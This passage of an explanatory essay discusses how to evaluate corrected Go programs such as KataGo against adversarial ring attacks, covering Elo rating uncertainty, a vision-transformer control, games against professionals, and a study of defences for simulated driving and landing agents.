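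The copies would then play each other. For a match of n games between nearly equal programs, the 95% interval extends about

680 / √n

rating points either side of the estimate. A thousand games give a margin of 22 points, and a margin of 10 takes about 4,600 games. The training would be the main expense. Going by the estimates of Tseng and colleagues, the official run used about 2,800 V100 GPU-days between the last uncorrected network and May 2023, so a control covering those five months would take about as much. That is more than it took to train the original cyclic attacker.

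The ratings in the table are also less certain than the differences between closely related programs. Wang and colleagues assumed from ELF OpenGo's 20 straight wins over professionals that it would beat the best human at least 90% of the time, then used matches between programs to estimate KataGo's ratings relative to ELF OpenGo's. In one match, the original KataGo without search won 27 of 3,200 games against an older KataGo with 1,600 visits, a gap of about 820 points. If the starting assumption is wrong, every rating in the table shifts, but the gap between v9 and the original stays the same.

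### A weaker network design

As a control for their vision transformer, Tseng and colleagues trained a small convolutional network from scratch with the same settings. After 121 V100 GPU-days, the control was about as strong as an eight-layer transformer that had five times as many parameters and had trained for about 365 GPU-days. The team hoped that switching to a transformer might remove the ring weakness, but the switch roughly tripled the compute needed to reach that strength.

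The final 16-layer transformer could probably have become stronger. The team trained another network of the same design on games from the official KataGo, and that network was about 277 points stronger. Some of the gap between the transformer and KataGo therefore comes from the transformer's training games rather than its design.

At 32,768 visits, the transformer's estimated rating is 14 points below the human record. The team's page *Vision transformer* lists the program's rating at this setting as 3,877, which is probably a mistake, because the paper gives that figure for the human record. The team also let the public play the program with 65,536 visits on the KGS server, where it played 1,000 ranked games and reached ninth place. Strong professionals rarely play there, so the team arranged three games against two of them.

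The program beat Yilun Yang, a 7-dan professional, by 12 points. It lost its first game to Ryan Li, a 4-dan professional, and won the second by 4 points. Two wins in three games give a 95% interval of about 9% to 99% for its win rate against such players, so these games are too few to estimate its average strength precisely.

The loss to Li, in the Flying Dagger opening, is more informative. According to KataGo's analysis, the transformer made several small errors before missing the capture of a single stone at move 34, and Li had a considerable advantage by move 61.

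At move 11 of the second game, the program gave Li another chance to play the Flying Dagger opening, which he declined as agreed. The program apparently did not avoid its weakness. A player who knows about the weakness could play this opening whenever the program allows it, and the program's overall rating would poorly predict the results of those games.

### What an average leaves out

An Elo rating summarizes a program's results against whichever opponents it played. Suppose a program scores 50% against its usual opponents but loses every game to one attacker. If one game in 1,000 is against that attacker, the program's average score falls to 49.95%, which lowers its rating by about a third of a point. Even after nearly four million games, the margin of error would be as large as that drop.

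The choice of opponent can also reverse a comparison. The original KataGo did slightly better than the patched version when the two played each other. But Wang and colleagues also tried simple scripted attacks, and one of them, Edge, won almost half its games as White against the original. None of the scripted attacks worked well against the patched version. A rating based only on games between the two KataGos would favour the original despite its weakness to Edge.

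### When strength and vulnerability rise together

Tseng and colleagues tracked both playing strength and losses to the original cyclic attacker during the training of the transformer and its convolutional control. In both runs, the networks became more vulnerable as they became stronger, whether they had one visit per move or 256. The vulnerability appeared early and showed no sign of going away. It dropped each time the team switched to a larger, randomly initialized transformer, but soon returned as the new network learned from its predecessor's games.

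The control was more vulnerable than the transformer at the same playing strength. Tseng and colleagues take this as a sign that transformers may be slightly more robust to ring attacks, although the final transformer still lost to an attacker trained against it.

The pattern may come from how the attacker was trained rather than from better players having more weaknesses. The attacker had trained against a strong version of KataGo, so it may do better against networks that play like that version. Weak networks might lose just as often to an attacker trained against them. Testing this would require training a new attacker against each saved network, with the same compute each time.

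A correction that weakens a program's ordinary play can look more successful than it is, because the program may lose fewer games to the old attacker partly by becoming more like a weaker network. Developers can check by testing an uncorrected network as strong as the corrected program against the same attacker. If that network also resists the attack, the correction may have done little except weaken the program.

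The 107-point loss in strength probably doesn't explain v9's success against the original attacker. Wang and colleagues found that the attack also worked well on a KataGo network from about a quarter of the way through training, in tests where the targets didn't use search. A loss of that size is unlikely to have removed a weakness that was already present so early in training.

### Defences that did more harm than the attacks

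A defence can reduce an agent's performance far more than the corrections to KataGo seem to have done. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) tested defences for agents that land a simulated spacecraft or drive on a simulated highway. The attacks slightly alter the numbers an agent observes, and the defences process those numbers before they reach the agent's network. They measured each agent's reward over a range of attack strengths and divided the result by its reward without an attack or a defence, so a score of 1 means no loss of performance.

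These are the scores of one highway agent across three kinds of attack:

| Defence | Score under attack |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| Add a little random noise | 1.00 |
| Round the observations | 0.98–0.99 |
| Average the last three observations | 0.53–0.55 |
| Take the median of the last five | 0.53–0.55 |
| Clip unusual values | 0.30–0.32 |
| Replace suspicious observations with earlier ones | 0.15–0.17 |

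The attacks hardly affected this agent when it had no defence, but with four of the six defences it lost nearly half its reward or more under attack. The published results don't include these defences without an attack, so they don't directly measure how much the defences alone reduced the reward. But since the attacks did so little on their own, the defences almost certainly caused most of the loss.

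Averaging the last three observations raised a spacecraft agent's score from 0.59 to 0.75 under the most damaging attack on that agent. Mohan and colleagues describe this defence as consistently strong, but it ruins the highway agent's driving. A developer who tested it only on the spacecraft agent could easily choose it for the highway agent too.

These results are weak evidence about how much strength a Go program loses when it trains on an exploit, because the attacks tamper with the agent's observations instead of using an adversarial opponent, and the defences don't retrain the agent. The defences are closer to KataGo's passing rule, which also changes a finished program's behaviour without changing its network. Developers can easily check whether such a defence weakens play by running the same agent with and without it when nobody is attacking.

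### What to measure besides a rating

A corrected Go program should play its predecessor at several search budgets, including no search at all. Training might worsen the network's first choice of move in a way that a long search corrects, so a match played only at 4,096 visits would miss the problem. Training might also distort the network's estimates of who is winning, which could do more harm when the program searches. Each setting needs enough games to detect a loss of the size the developers want to rule out.

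The program should also play opponents other than its predecessor, such as older KataGo networks, unrelated programs and professionals. The program and its predecessor share most of their training and may have the same weaknesses, which games between them would not expose. The games should also cover the conditions in which people will use the program. KataGo normally trains under several scoring rules and with varying numbers of extra points for White, but v9's additional training used one set of rules. A match under those rules can't show whether v9 became worse under others or in handicap games.

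The most useful extra test uses ordinary positions that resemble the exploit but call for a different response. After a correction for rings, these would include rings that are already safe, where another defensive move wastes a turn. For the gift attack, they would include positions where giving up two stones is the best move, and for the passing rule, standoffs where the program should pass. Developers could run the old and corrected programs on the same positions and count how often each one defends unnecessarily and how many points it loses by doing so.

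Suppose such positions decide 2% of games, and the old program wins half of those. If a crude fix turns half of those wins into losses, the new program's overall score falls by only half a percentage point, or about 3.5 rating points. A match would need nearly 40,000 games to reach a margin of error that small. A test on 200 of these positions would probably reveal the problem in an afternoon.
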